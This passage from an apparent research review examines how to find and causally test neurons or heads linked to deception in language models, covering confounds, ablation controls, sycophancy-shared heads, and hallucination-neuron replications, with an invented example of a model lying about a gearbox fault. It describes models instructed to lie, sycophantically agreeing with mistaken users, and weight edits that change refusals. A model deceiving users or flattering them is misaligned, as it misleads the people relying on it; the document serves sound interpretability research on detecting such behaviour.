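With about 14 well-chosen directions, the probe improved to about 0.93 on the report and 0.83 on the test answers. Most of these were not the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily. The heavily weighted directions appeared to encode surface features of the role-playing data, though Yoo and Skapars judged this from examples and a language model's descriptions, without intervening on the directions. If single neurons behave the same way, a neuron that ranks well on several datasets may be a better candidate than one that ranks first on a single dataset.

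Negation is easier to control for. Jayabahu cites a 2024 finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. Adding negated statements separated the two. The dealer's replies need a similar balance, so the buyer should sometimes ask "Is the gearbox sound?", where the lie is "yes".

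### Representing deception without deceiving

Language models learn from novels, court reports and news stories about fraud. To predict such text well, a model has to keep track of who is lying to whom. It may therefore have neurons that respond to deception as a topic, whoever is deceiving. When the model plans a lie, its prompt and trace often involve that topic, which would activate these neurons. They would also be active when the model summarises a fraud trial, warns a buyer about crooked dealers or explains why it refuses to lie.

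Apollo's researchers found that their probe responded far less to ordinary chat unrelated to deception. They saw this as a hint that the probe might partly detect text related to deception instead of text that actually deceives.

Conversely, a model may deny the gearbox fault without representing the denial as deceptive, as may be the case in the silent denial. A neuron that encodes the concept of deception would not activate on that lie.

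To test for this, a researcher crosses the topic of deception with the act. The two informative groups are honest replies about lying and lies that never mention lying:

| | The model deceives | The model is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Text is about deception | Discusses how to fool the buyer, then denies the fault | Explains how dealers hide gearbox faults |
| Text isn't about deception | Discusses the price, then denies the fault | Describes the gearbox correctly |

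The usual design compares the top left with the bottom right, but a concept neuron and a deception neuron both do well on that comparison. Comparing the bottom left with the top right distinguishes them, because a neuron that tracks the act of deception should score well above 0.5, while one that tracks only the concept should score well below 0.5. The same text can also appear in the user's message, so that the model reads a lie without telling one.

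A neuron that activates strongly on the fraud trial may still play a part in the model's own lies. The model might use one representation of deception for both characters and itself, just as it might use one representation of Paris for both reading and writing the name. Such a neuron could contribute to lying and still be useless for detecting the model's lies, because it would also activate whenever anybody mentioned fraud. To find out whether it contributes, a researcher has to change its activation while the model lies.

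### Effort, conflict and self-interest

Lying often means overriding the answer the model would otherwise give, so a neuron might track that conflict. The likelihood test comes close to checking this, because it makes the false answer the easy one. Apollo's instruction-pair probe fell to 0.399 there, while the Did-You-Lie probe still scored 1.000, so conflict can explain what some detectors respond to, but not all. Nobody appears to have run such a test on single neurons.

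In the most careful experiment on this problem, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024, *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*) scanned the brains of 33 people during a game for money. Each participant saw two options, such as $10 for themselves and $7 for another player, or the reverse. The other player chose between them without seeing the amounts, relying on the participant's message.

In the deception game, the message is a factual claim, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B", while in the control game it is a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A". The payoffs and choices are the same, and a participant can be equally selfish in both games, but a stated preference can't be true or false in this setting. If a brain pattern reflects deception, it shouldn't predict selfish choices in the control game.

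A classifier trained on the deception game could distinguish a new participant's average brain image for lies from their average image for truths with 78.8% accuracy. It also distinguished selfish from generous choices in the control game with 69.7% accuracy. The difference between the two accuracies wasn't statistically significant, although with 33 people a real difference of that size could easily go undetected. For single decisions, the AUROCs were 0.566 for lies versus truths and 0.554 for selfish versus generous choices. When the researchers mixed lies with choices that were selfish but not deceptive, the classifier couldn't tell the two apart.

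Much of the signal therefore came from something the two games share, such as self-interest, weighing up gains or discomfort at breaking a social norm. To remove it, Lee and colleagues adjusted the classifier's weights. If b is the list of weights and C lists how strongly each point in the brain varies with selfish choices in the control game, the corrected weights are

b − [(C · b) / (C · C)] × C

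For example, with two points, b = (2, 1) and C = (1, 1), the corrected weights are (0.5, −0.5). Activity that rises equally at both points, as it does with selfishness, now cancels out.

After the correction, the classifier's AUROC for lies in single decisions was still 0.560, and its output no longer correlated with selfishness in the control game. It could also distinguish lies from merely selfish choices, with an AUROC of 0.533. So there was a weak signal specific to the deception game. This signal remained in the superior frontal gyrus, which earlier studies had linked to deception, but disappeared at the left occipital pole, which is part of the visual system.

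Even this signal may not reflect deception. Every deceptive message in the game was also false, and the control messages were neither true nor false, so a brain region that behaved like neuron U would still have shown the signal after the correction.

A neuron search could copy the design by giving a model the same two games. The correction is harder to copy because it subtracts one unit's activity from another's, and a researcher looking at a single neuron can only keep or discard it. Lee and colleagues tried the equivalent of discarding neurons when they excluded every point in the brain that responded to the control game. This removed the confounding signal, but the classifier also lost much of its ability to predict lies. If neurons also mix deception with the confounding signal, a pair of them might isolate deception even if neither does alone.

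## Testing whether the model uses the neuron

A neuron search only records activations, so it can't show whether the model uses the neuron. A neuron could track deception on new data, with every confound balanced, and still have no influence on what the model writes. To test for that influence, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation while the model is answering and see whether the answer changes.

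### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A neuron can matter to deception in three senses, and each has its own test:

- *Necessity.* The model lies less without the neuron. The researcher ablates it on prompts where the model normally lies.
- *Sufficiency.* The neuron's activity is enough to turn an honest answer into a lie while the rest of the model works as usual. The researcher records its activation during a lie and patches it into an honest answer to a matched prompt, or amplifies it.
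- *Specificity.* Changing the neuron affects deception and little else. The researcher repeats the same intervention on tasks that involve no deception.

A neuron can be sufficient to cause a lie without being necessary for it. Suppose the dealer's model denies the gearbox fault whenever an internal score is above zero. The score starts at −1, and each of three neurons adds 2 when the model lies and nothing when it is honest. The score is then −1 in an honest answer and 5 in a lie. Patching one neuron's lying activation into the honest answer gives −1 + 2 = 1, so the model lies. But ablating one neuron during a lie gives 5 − 2 = 3, so the model still lies. It answers honestly only when all three are ablated, which returns the score to −1.

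*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this result for an idealised model. Without further assumptions, the effect of patching a unit puts no limit on the effect of ablating it, or vice versa. Researchers often call a component "the mechanism" because patching it changes the behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that patching other components may work just as well.

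Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give formulas for two of the three properties. They selected the units that mattered most for each of six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions, and ablated them:

necessity = (accuracy with random units ablated − accuracy with selected units ablated) / accuracy with nothing ablated

specificity gap = drop on a task from ablating its own units − average drop on that task from ablating the other tasks' units

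When the units were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, one selection method gave a specificity gap of only 0.7 percentage points. The units selected for different tasks overlapped heavily, so ablating another task's units did about as much harm as ablating a task's own. For single neurons the gap was 29.4 points, which is encouraging for a neuron search, but the important neurons changed from one question to the next. Typically, about 4% of the neurons selected for a single question were also selected for at least half of the other questions in the same task. None of the tasks involved deception, but the neurons necessary for lying may well change from one lie to the next too.

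### What to change the activation to

The researcher can set a neuron to zero, to its average, or to its value on a matched prompt. These can be very different amounts of change. Ahmad and colleagues, who found the one or two neurons behind True/False verdicts, put them on a common scale. Adapted to lying, with v for the new activation, the size of the change is

k = (activation in the lie − v) / (activation in the lie − activation in the honest answer)

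Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 in a lie and 3 in the matched honest answer. Patching in the honest value gives k = 1, and patching in the average of the two, 4, gives k = 0.5. Zeroing the neuron gives k = 2.5, which moves it two and a half times as far as the difference between lying and honesty, perhaps to a value it never takes on such prompts. For a neuron with activations of 1 in the lie and −1 in the honest answer, zeroing gives only k = 0.5. Zeroing therefore changes the second neuron much less than the first, relative to the difference between lying and honesty, so the two results are not directly comparable.

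Patching from a matched prompt avoids this problem, but the new activation may disrupt the model just because it comes from another text. Merrill and Srivastava included a good control for this when they patched attention heads in reasoning traces. Besides honest activations, they patched in activations from deceptive sentences in other traces, averaged over ten of them. If the honest activations reduce deception because they encode honesty, the deceptive ones shouldn't reduce it.

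Researchers should amplify a neuron at several strengths, because a single large increase can break the model in a way that looks like an effect on lying. If the neuron promotes lying, the lying rate should rise and fall with its activation over the normal range. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) plots such curves for six learned features in Llama 3.3 70B with labels like "Acts of deception and dishonesty". On a truthfulness benchmark, the model scored 0.44 when the researchers suppressed such features and 0.20 when they amplified them. That comparison can't show whether suppression made the model more truthful or amplification made it worse at answering. The study also found that the same steering caused little systematic change in whether the model produced forbidden content, which is some evidence that the steering has a specific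 effect.

### Telling encoding from damage

Suppose three searches each return a set of 20 neurons, and ablating any one set cuts the dealer's lies from 80% to 42%. Only one of the searches has found neurons that might encode deception.

In the invented results below, the deception task gives the model a motive to deny faults. The researcher sorts its replies into lies, true answers and everything else, such as garbled text. The honest task asks about vans but gives the model no motive to lie, and half of the vans have no faults. The general test consists of exam questions. The three sets of neurons come from the same layers and have similar activations, so they can share controls.

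| Neurons ablated | Lies | True answers | Neither | Honest task, correct | General test, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 16% | 4% | 95% | 70% |
| Set J | 42% | 53% | 5% | 94% | 69% |
| Set K | 42% | 17% | 41% | 61% | 44% |
| Set L | 42% | 54% | 4% | 72% | 69% |
| Random, same layers | 79% | 16% | 5% | 95% | 70% |
| Matched for activation size | 74% | 18% | 8% | 92% | 67% |

Ablating set K only damages the model. The model lies less because it can no longer answer, and it gives hardly any more true answers. A researcher who reported only the lying rate would miss this.

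The problem with Set L is harder to detect. Removing these neurons makes the model give true answers instead of lies and doesn't hurt its exam score. But the neurons promote the word "No", and without them the model also says "Yes, there's a fault" about vans that have none. The honest task reveals this only because half of its vans have no fault.

Ablating set J turns the lies into true answers and barely changes the other two tasks, as one would expect if these neurons encode deception. But the confounds from the search still apply. For example, ablating neurons that respond to an instruction to lie could produce the same results.

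The two controls differ because most neurons are nearly inactive at any given token, so removing 20 random ones does almost nothing. *Truth Neurons* used this weaker kind of control. Removing 20 neurons that normally add as much to the residual stream as set J is a fairer comparison, and here it lowers lying by 6 points. The remaining 74 − 42 = 32 points of J's effect therefore depend on which neurons J contains. Li and Subramani's formula, applied to the lying rate instead of accuracy, gives a necessity of 32 / 80 = 0.40. The matching should use activation times the length of the output vector, since activation alone depends on an arbitrary scale. It should also be repeated with many matched sets to measure how much their effects vary.

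Lying is usually harder than telling the truth, because the model has to work out the true answer and then produce a plausible alternative. Mild damage to the model could therefore reduce lying without hurting performance on an easy honest task. The game of opposites would be a harder control, because the model also has to say something false but deceives nobody.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show how much the direction of a change matters, using learned features instead of neurons. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true/false questions incorrectly, then ablated 16 features that ranked highly both for their alignment with a truth probe and for their estimated influence on the answer. This changed 12.1% of the answers. Ablating the 16 features best aligned with the probe changed only 6.1%, even though it shifted the probe's reading more than three times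 as much. Ablating random features changed 0.8%. Picking units by how well they fit a detector is therefore a poor way to find the ones the model uses.

Every reply was still "True" or "False", so the model passed the check for garbled output. But ablation didn't make it honest. In a run with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so roughly 74 of the 90 changed answers went from right to wrong. Before the ablation, the model had answered "True" to 89% of the statements, so it already wasn't following the instruction to lie very well. Tiwari and colleagues accurately say that the ablation controlled the output but didn't restore honesty.

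### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

A unit can have a large, specific effect and still be mislabeled. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for attention heads that contribute to both sycophancy and lying in twelve open models. In the sycophancy prompts, a user gives a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In the "lying" prompts, the model judges whether a statement is true or false, so nobody is lying. Pandey uses "lying" to refer to an internal signal that distinguishes false assertions from true ones, and tested instructed lying separately in seven models.

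Pandey ranked the heads on each task by how much their average output differed between right and wrong answers, then compared the top √N heads from each list, where N is the number of heads in the model. Two random lists of that length would share about one head.

| Model | Heads on each list | Shared by sycophancy and true/false judgement | Shared by sycophancy and instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|
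| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 24 | 11 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 23 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 | 26 |

Across all twelve models, sycophancy and true/false judgement shared 40% to 87% of their top heads. The overlap with instructed lying was smaller in most models. In Gemma-2-2B, it was hardly larger than the overlap of 5 heads that Pandey found after removing the judgement of correctness from the comparison task. Tracing individual connections between heads gives better evidence. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of the connections shared by all three tasks correlated at 0.97 or more between tasks.

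When Pandey zeroed the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model agreed with mistaken users 81% of the time instead of 28%. Its accuracy at judging whether statements were true barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The model apparently needs these heads to contradict a user, but not to recognise a false statement.

The study also compares the shared heads with matched heads, whose output weights are equally large. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the shared heads shifted the gap between the scores for agreeing and disagreeing by 3.91, compared with 0.61 for the matched heads and 0.22 for random ones. In Mistral-7B, the shifts were 0.45, 0.31 and 0.01. Zeroing the matched heads in Mistral-7B therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of zeroing the shared heads, so a comparison with random heads alone would have made the shared heads look far more distinctive than they are.

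Another possible explanation for the Gemma result is that the heads just promote "no". Pandey found that the direction they share is associated with words such as "neither" and "nothing" at one end and "yup" and "yes" at the other. Asking "Am I wrong?" would help settle this, because the sycophantic answer to a mistaken user would be "no" instead of "yes". If the heads just promote "no", zeroing them should make the model less sycophantic on that question.

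Qwen3-8B initially agreed with mistaken users every time, and zeroing its shared heads cut agreement by 61 points, the opposite of what happened in Gemma. Its accuracy on true/false statements stayed at 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so this test couldn't have revealed a loss of knowledge. In two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, patching the shared heads changed the models' output, but replacing the heads' outputs with averages had no clear effect on sycophancy. Pandey concludes that the heads in these larger models are sufficient but not necessary.

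Switching off the Gemma heads made the model endorse more falsehoods, so naming them "deception heads" after comparing lies with truths would have described nearly the opposite of what they do. In Qwen3-8B, the effect reversed. Many of the same heads also ranked highly when users asked the models to agree with opinions that have no right answer, but their outputs then pointed in an unrelated direction. A neuron can't change direction like this because its output vector is fixed, but later layers may use that vector for several purposes. Calling something a "deception neuron" is therefore a claim about every task in which it is active, so the tests should cover sycophancy, role-play, honest disagreement and true/false judgement as well as lies.

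### Whether scores find the units that matter

Ablating every neuron takes a lot of compute, so researchers normally ablate only the highest-scoring ones. *Faithfulness to Refusal*, a study from July 2026, tests whether the scores identify the right ones by zeroing single rows of a model's weight matrices. Each row of the gate and up projections is one of a neuron's two input vectors, and zeroing either one makes the neuron's activation zero. Rows of the other matrices don't correspond to neurons.

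The first test sets to zero the 30% of rows that a score ranks as least important, which should do little harm. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity measures the harm, and is higher when a model predicts text less well. The middle column shows how closely a ranking based on 8 sample texts matched one based on 128, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Score | Match between rankings | Perplexity after zeroing |
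|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Wanda (weights × activation) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP (related to RelP) | 0.913 | 830 |

The two most reproducible rankings were by far the worst. A perplexity of 139,874 is about what the model would get by giving every token in its vocabulary equal probability. So if a deception search finds the same neurons in every sample of answers, that is no evidence that the model uses them.

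The second test is closer to deception because it targets one behaviour. The researchers used LRP to look for rows that make the model comply with harmful requests, then zeroed them to make it refuse. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. On requests involving hate, the unedited model refused 49% of the time, compared with 81% after zeroing the LRP rows and 27% after zeroing random ones. On medical requests, it refused 77% of the time after zeroing the LRP rows and 0.3% after zeroing random ones. But the medical edit removed a tenth of the rows, and at that level the model could no longer solve any maths word problems, so the edit resembles set K more than set J.

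The audit calls the chosen rows "specific" because random rows in the same layers don't have the same effect. They are much less specific in another sense, because editing them also changes other behaviour. Even the edits for hate and crime lowered accuracy on maths problems by 22 to 34 percentage points, and refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

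Integrated gradients and LRP both produced lists of rows that were sufficient to make the model refuse, but the top 1% of rows on the two lists overlapped by only 3% to 6%. The audit explicitly does not claim that these rows are necessary for refusal. If deception works the same way, two research groups could publish almost entirely different lists of deception neurons for the same model, and both lists could pass a test of sufficiency.

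Doubts about selective units are older than today's language models. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, studied image classifiers, in which many units respond mainly to one class of image, such as dogs. They measured a unit's selectivity as

selectivity = (average for its favourite class − average for the others) / (average for its favourite class + average for the others)

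Leavitt and Morcos tested whether a network needs to learn selective units, which ablating units in a finished network can't show. They added selectivity to the quantity that training optimises, so they could raise or lower it in all units at once. In one network, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost only about 2% in accuracy. Raising selectivity made the networks worse, in one case reducing accuracy to about 25%.

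They also checked that the networks hadn't moved the selectivity into combinations of units. The networks could evidently classify images without units that respond to a single class, which undermines the assumption that a unit with a high AUROC must be there because the network needs it. An ordinary trained network may still use the selective units it has, though, and image classes are very different from deception.

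### How often a random neuron has a striking effect

If pushing one neuron makes a model lie, researchers still need to test whether the model uses that neuron when it lies unprompted by a push, because many pushes can produce false answers. In Neuron Persona Library's steering experiment on Qwen3-8B, 34,220 of 884,736 pushes (3.9%) made the model answer "Who are you?" as someone or something other than an AI, and another 35,074 led to off-topic replies.

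At that rate, someone who picked 20 neurons at random and pushed each both ways would have about a 79% chance of getting at least one new persona, if the results were independent. They could then publish the neuron that makes Qwen take on the persona of a smallpox virus. The effect would be real and mostly repeatable (when the library reran 580 clear personas in three different batch layouts, 536 reproduced), but it would not be evidence that the neuron has anything to do with personas when the model runs normally.

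The same reasoning applies to lies. A researcher should push a few hundred random neurons with the same strength and the same prompts, and count how many make the model lie. If 4% of them do, one candidate that does so is weak evidence, and the best of 20 candidates is no evidence. The control also has to follow exactly the same procedure as the test of the candidates. The library started with a very strong push and tried weaker ones if the reply was incoherent, up to four strengths, so each neuron had several chances to produce something strange. The 4% figure applies only to this model, this question and these strengths, so it can't serve as a base rate for lying.

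### Why a null result is ambiguous

If the researcher ablates the neuron and the model lies as often as before, the neuron may be irrelevant, or there may be other neurons like it, as in the example with three neurons that each add 2.

Later parts of the model can also make up for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer often caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads, though the repair was imperfect and noisy.

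Ahmad and colleagues propose that some later units in the intact model already counteract the neurons that carry the verdict, so their explanation doesn't require the model to react to damage. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the score for lying, and a later neuron responds to its output by subtracting 1.5. Ablating the first neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by only 2.5, which understates the first neuron's contribution by more than a third.

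The researchers use "counterweights" for units that oppose the signal from the two main neurons. One counterweight in Gemma 2 9B normally lowered the model's preference for the correct verdict by 2.1. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal, this neuron's effect rose steadily to +3.9. Of 81 later units they tested in four models, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. They chose units linked to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may be different elsewhere. They haven't tested lying.

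Sometimes the score is already at its limit before the intervention. In Pandey's experiments, Qwen3-8B agreed with mistaken users 100% of the time, so no intervention could have increased its measured sycophancy. The test may also use too few prompts. With 100 separate prompts in each condition, a real fall in lying from 80% to 70% is only about 1.6 standard errors, so the researcher would often miss it.

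*Attribution Graph Analysis of Instructed Deception in Large Language Models*, a student project by Azmain at the College of Wooster, gives a small example of an ambiguous null result. Azmain gave Qwen3-4B made-up facts and prompts that differed only in whether the instruction was to answer "correctly" or "incorrectly". Ten learned features were active in all seven of the lying cases and in none of the truthful ones. Removing any one of them didn't make the model answer truthfully. Three of the features had labels related to correctness, and suppressing those made the lie stronger. The model gave the true answer only when Azmain multiplied all ten features by −2.

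Azmain concludes that the features work collectively and that the correctness features counteract the lie. That may be right, but features of this kind are normally zero or positive, so multiplying them by −2 puts the model in a state it wouldn't reach on its own. Azmain doesn't report multiplying ten random features by −2 for comparison. It's also possible that all ten of Azmain's features respond to the word "incorrectly" rather than to lying.

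To make a null result more informative, researchers can ablate candidates in groups as well as one at a time. They can also record later neurons' activations in the intact model and hold them at those values during the ablation, so that those neurons can't compensate. A third option is to patch the candidate's activation from lies into honest answers, where backup neurons don't hide its effect. If the neuron still has no effect in a test large enough to detect a moderate one, the model probably doesn't use it for that kind of lie, however well its activation tracks deception.

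## Whether deception sits in a few neurons at all

Suppose 20 neurons pass every test so far. Their activations distinguish the van dealer's lies from its honest replies on new data, and the model lies much less when a researcher ablates them. The researcher could then make three different claims:

- *Prediction.* The neurons' activations reveal whether the model is lying.
- *Influence.* Changing those activations changes how often the model lies.
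- *Location.* Deception sits in these neurons and not in others.

The tests support the first two claims but not the third. If another 500 neurons carry the same signal, a second search might return a different 20 that predict and influence lying just as well. To support the claim about location, a study would need to show that repeated searches find the same neurons and that the remaining neurons are clearly worse at predicting and influencing lying. No study of deception appears to have tested this, and the closest evidence is about hallucination.

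### Two neurons with the same signal

Sparse probes are especially likely to mislead researchers about location. Here are two made-up neurons whose activations on the dealer's replies differ only in D1 and D2:

| Neuron | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Z | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

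Y and Z both have an AUROC of 1.0, and their activations correlate at 0.99. If D2 is held out, Y is slightly higher than Z on D1 and equal to it on all the other remaining replies. Moving weight from Z to Y then improves the probe's prediction for D1 without changing its other predictions or the L1 penalty, which depends only on the total weight. So Y gets all the weight. If D1 is held out instead, Z gets it all.

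When two neurons carry the same signal, a probe with an L2 penalty uses both. Giving one neuron a weight of 1 adds a penalty of λ × (1² + 0²) = λ, while giving each a weight of 0.5 adds only λ × (0.5² + 0.5²) = λ/2. Splitting the weight also changes how the neurons rank. If a total weight of 1 is split across ten near-copies, each gets about 0.1, and a lone neuron with a weaker signal and a weight of 0.3 outranks all of them. Under an L1 penalty, one of the ten might rank first and the other nine wouldn't appear in the ranking.

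Y and Z may also do different things. Their output vectors could point in unrelated directions, and the model's denial of the gearbox fault might depend on Z alone. Only ablating each neuron separately would show whether it does.

### The audit of the hallucination neurons

In 2026, Cavus and colleagues checked whether the *H-Neurons* method has this problem. They repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, its medical counterpart, with 2,000 questions from each of three datasets. For simplicity, they labeled whole responses instead of individual tokens.

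They propose five checks. The first three test whether the selected neurons have near-copies, whether the search returns the same list on resampled training data, and whether L1 and L2 probes agree. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B.

| Check | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons that correlate above 0.7 with an unselected one | More than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
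| Average overlap between lists from resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that are also at the top of the L2 ranking | Below 50% | 1 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

All nine results are warnings. The trivia results come from a repeat of the search that picked ten neurons instead of nine. If both lists contain ten neurons, an overlap of 0.47 (shared neurons divided by distinct neurons across the two lists) means that they share between six and seven.

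The fourth check compares ablating the selected neurons with ablating random ones from the same layers. Ablation lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points for Gemma on trivia and by 0.9 points for MedGemma on biomedical questions.

The fifth check compares neuron lists from different datasets and models, and an overlap near zero is the warning sign. In Gemma, the trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons, the trivia and web-question lists shared one, and the biomedical and web-question lists shared none. Gemma's trivia list and MedGemma's biomedical list shared three. Two random lists of ten and eight neurons would share 0.0002 neurons on average, so the overlap of four isn't luck. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 recurred across datasets and across models, which makes it the best candidate for a separate test. Cavus and colleagues suggest ablating it alone but haven't done so.

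They also tested each probe on the other datasets. The table gives the AUROC in Gemma:

| Trained on | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The NQ-Open probe reached 0.809 on biomedical questions although it used none of the neurons on the biomedical list. So a probe can predict hallucination in a new subject even when a search in that subject picks entirely different neurons. This is strong evidence against a unique location, and it doesn't depend on any of the thresholds.

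Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons predict and influence hallucination, but that nothing singles them out as its location.

### Problems with the audit

The conclusion about location is more convincing than the one about influence. In MedGemma, ablating random neurons raised accuracy from 48.6% to 50.4%, a change twice as large as the drop from ablating the selected ones. The audit reports only one random-ablation result per condition and doesn't measure how much these results vary. Its significance test compares ablating the selected neurons with no ablation, not with ablating random neurons, so the claim of an effect beyond the random baseline is untested.

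Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy, but it should have raised accuracy if they caused hallucinations. This may be because the audit kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, so its lists may include neurons that help the model answer correctly. The original study kept only neurons with positive weights, which are more active in hallucinated answers. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly in both models, which would fit the idea that changing these neurons disrupts the models in general. Cavus and colleagues didn't test whether the models' other abilities survived, and they name this as the most important next step.

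The resampling check by Cavus and colleagues used only five resamples, and its overlap threshold of 0.7 is very strict for short lists. Replacing one neuron in a list of four lowers the overlap to 3/5 = 0.6. The audit describes its thresholds as guidelines.

The correlations are too strong to be due to chance. With 1,000 training examples, the strongest correlation expected by chance among 348,160 neurons is about 0.15. The neurons may be near-copies of each other, but there are two other possible explanations. First, two neurons that each correlate at 0.84 with the label will correlate at about 0.7 with each other even if they have nothing else in common. That might explain some of the biomedical correlations, though hardly those for web questions, where the signal is weak. Second, the CETT score divides every neuron's contribution by the length of its layer's total output, so all of the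 layer's scores rise when that output is small. Calculating the correlations separately for faithful and hallucinated answers would settle the first point, and repeating the calculation with raw activations would settle the second.

The audit's claim to have exceeded the original study's detection results on two datasets is based on comparing different quantities. The audit's gap of 0.311 on trivia is its probe's AUROC minus 0.5, while the original study's 0.149 is the difference in accuracy between a probe on selected neurons and a probe on random ones.

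### A second replication

Nguyen's *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons* also reports an independent replication on Gemma 3 4B, though it is a personal write-up. Its 38-neuron probe was 76.5% accurate on held-out trivia questions, compared with 76.9% for about 35 neurons in the original study. *Core story*, a later summary of the project, gives an accuracy between 73.6% and 79.5%.

Nguyen also ran the control that the original study lacked. Amplifying the 38 neurons made the model adopt false information from the prompt 6.3 percentage points more often, while amplifying random neurons had no such effect. This result supports the claim about influence better than the audit does. But on 86% of the test items, the result was the same at every scaling strength.

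Neuron 4288 in layer 20 had the largest weight but was a poor candidate. It dropped out of the probe when Nguyen loosened the L1 penalty, and it failed several causal tests. A looser penalty lets the probe use more neurons, so one would expect the most important neuron to stay, but it can drop out if the added neurons together carry its signal better, as a group of near-copies might. A researcher who had used only the first penalty would probably have called neuron 4288 the model's main hallucination neuron.

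Nguyen found measurement errors as well. At high strengths, the model wrote out its answers instead of giving a letter, and the scoring script wrongly counted these as resistance to false information. Jailbreaks seemed to succeed 6.2 points more often with amplification when responses were cut off at 256 tokens. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the increase was 3.0 points and no longer statistically significant, because many responses that had seemed safe became harmful later on. A test that amplifies deception neurons could similarly miss a lie if it cuts off the dealer's reply too early.

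### Removing one direction after another

Boxo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that information about deception is spread out, though they studied directions rather than neurons. They had six models argue for the right or wrong answer to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as business ethics, nutrition and marketing. They then used probes on the residual stream at the last token to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

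Accuracy was close to chance in the 1.5-billion-parameter models and 70% to 80% in the ordinary models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. It exceeded 90% in a 7-billion-parameter model trained for reasoning.

The researchers then removed the direction that the probe used and trained a new probe on what was left. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to a length of 1, the new activation vector is

x′ = x − (w · x) × w

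For example, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the dot product is 2 and x′ is (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of x′ and w is zero, so the first probe gets no information from x′. If only one direction distinguished the two kinds of argument, the second probe would perform at chance. But Boxo and colleagues repeated the procedure about 20 times in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 times in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B before the probes' accuracy fell to chance.

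However, a hundred directions could come from fewer mechanisms. One early neuron could activate many later ones, each adding its own output vector. Arguments for wrong answers may also differ from honest ones in how specific or confident they are, and each difference can add a direction.

The trend with model size has other possible explanations. Larger models have a wider residual stream, which leaves more directions to remove, and their probes start at higher accuracy. They also follow the instruction better. A judge counted 66.5% of the smallest model's responses as deceptive and 79.2% of Qwen 14B's, so the small model's labels contain more errors. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for wrong arguments may not capture true deception.

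### What a neuron search would find

If many neurons share the signal, each one may look useless. Suppose a detector that combines k independent neurons has an AUROC of 0.95, that all k neurons contribute equally, and that their activations follow a normal curve. The standardised difference of the combination is then √k times that of a single neuron, and

AUROC of one neuron = Φ(2.33 / √(2k))

Here 2.33 is the standardised difference that gives an AUROC of 0.95, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

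| Neurons sharing the signal | AUROC of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 |

In a search with 100 honest and 100 deceptive answers, the best of the neurons in Gemma 3 4B that are unrelated to deception reaches an AUROC of about 0.69 by chance. If ten neurons share the deception signal, they barely stand out from the unrelated ones. If a hundred share it, some unrelated neurons will rank above most of them, even though the hundred together detect nearly every lie. A failed search for single neurons is therefore no evidence that the model lacks a representation of deception.

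A researcher who has a good probe can measure how concentrated its signal is. The residual stream is a sum, so the difference in the probe's score between a lie and a matched honest answer is also a sum. With v for the probe's direction and d for the neuron's output vector, each neuron contributes

(activation in the lie − activation in the honest answer) × (d · v)

Suppose the scores differ by 10, attention contributes nothing, three neurons contribute 3, 2 and 1, and 400 neurons contribute 0.01 each. Those three neurons account for 60% of the difference, but reaching 90% takes 303 neurons. So whether the signal sits in a few neurons depends on how much of it the researcher wants to explain. The calculation only covers how the probe predicts deception, and the model's answer may not depend on the direction the probe reads. It also needs an adjustment in models such as Gemma 3 that rescale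 each block's output.

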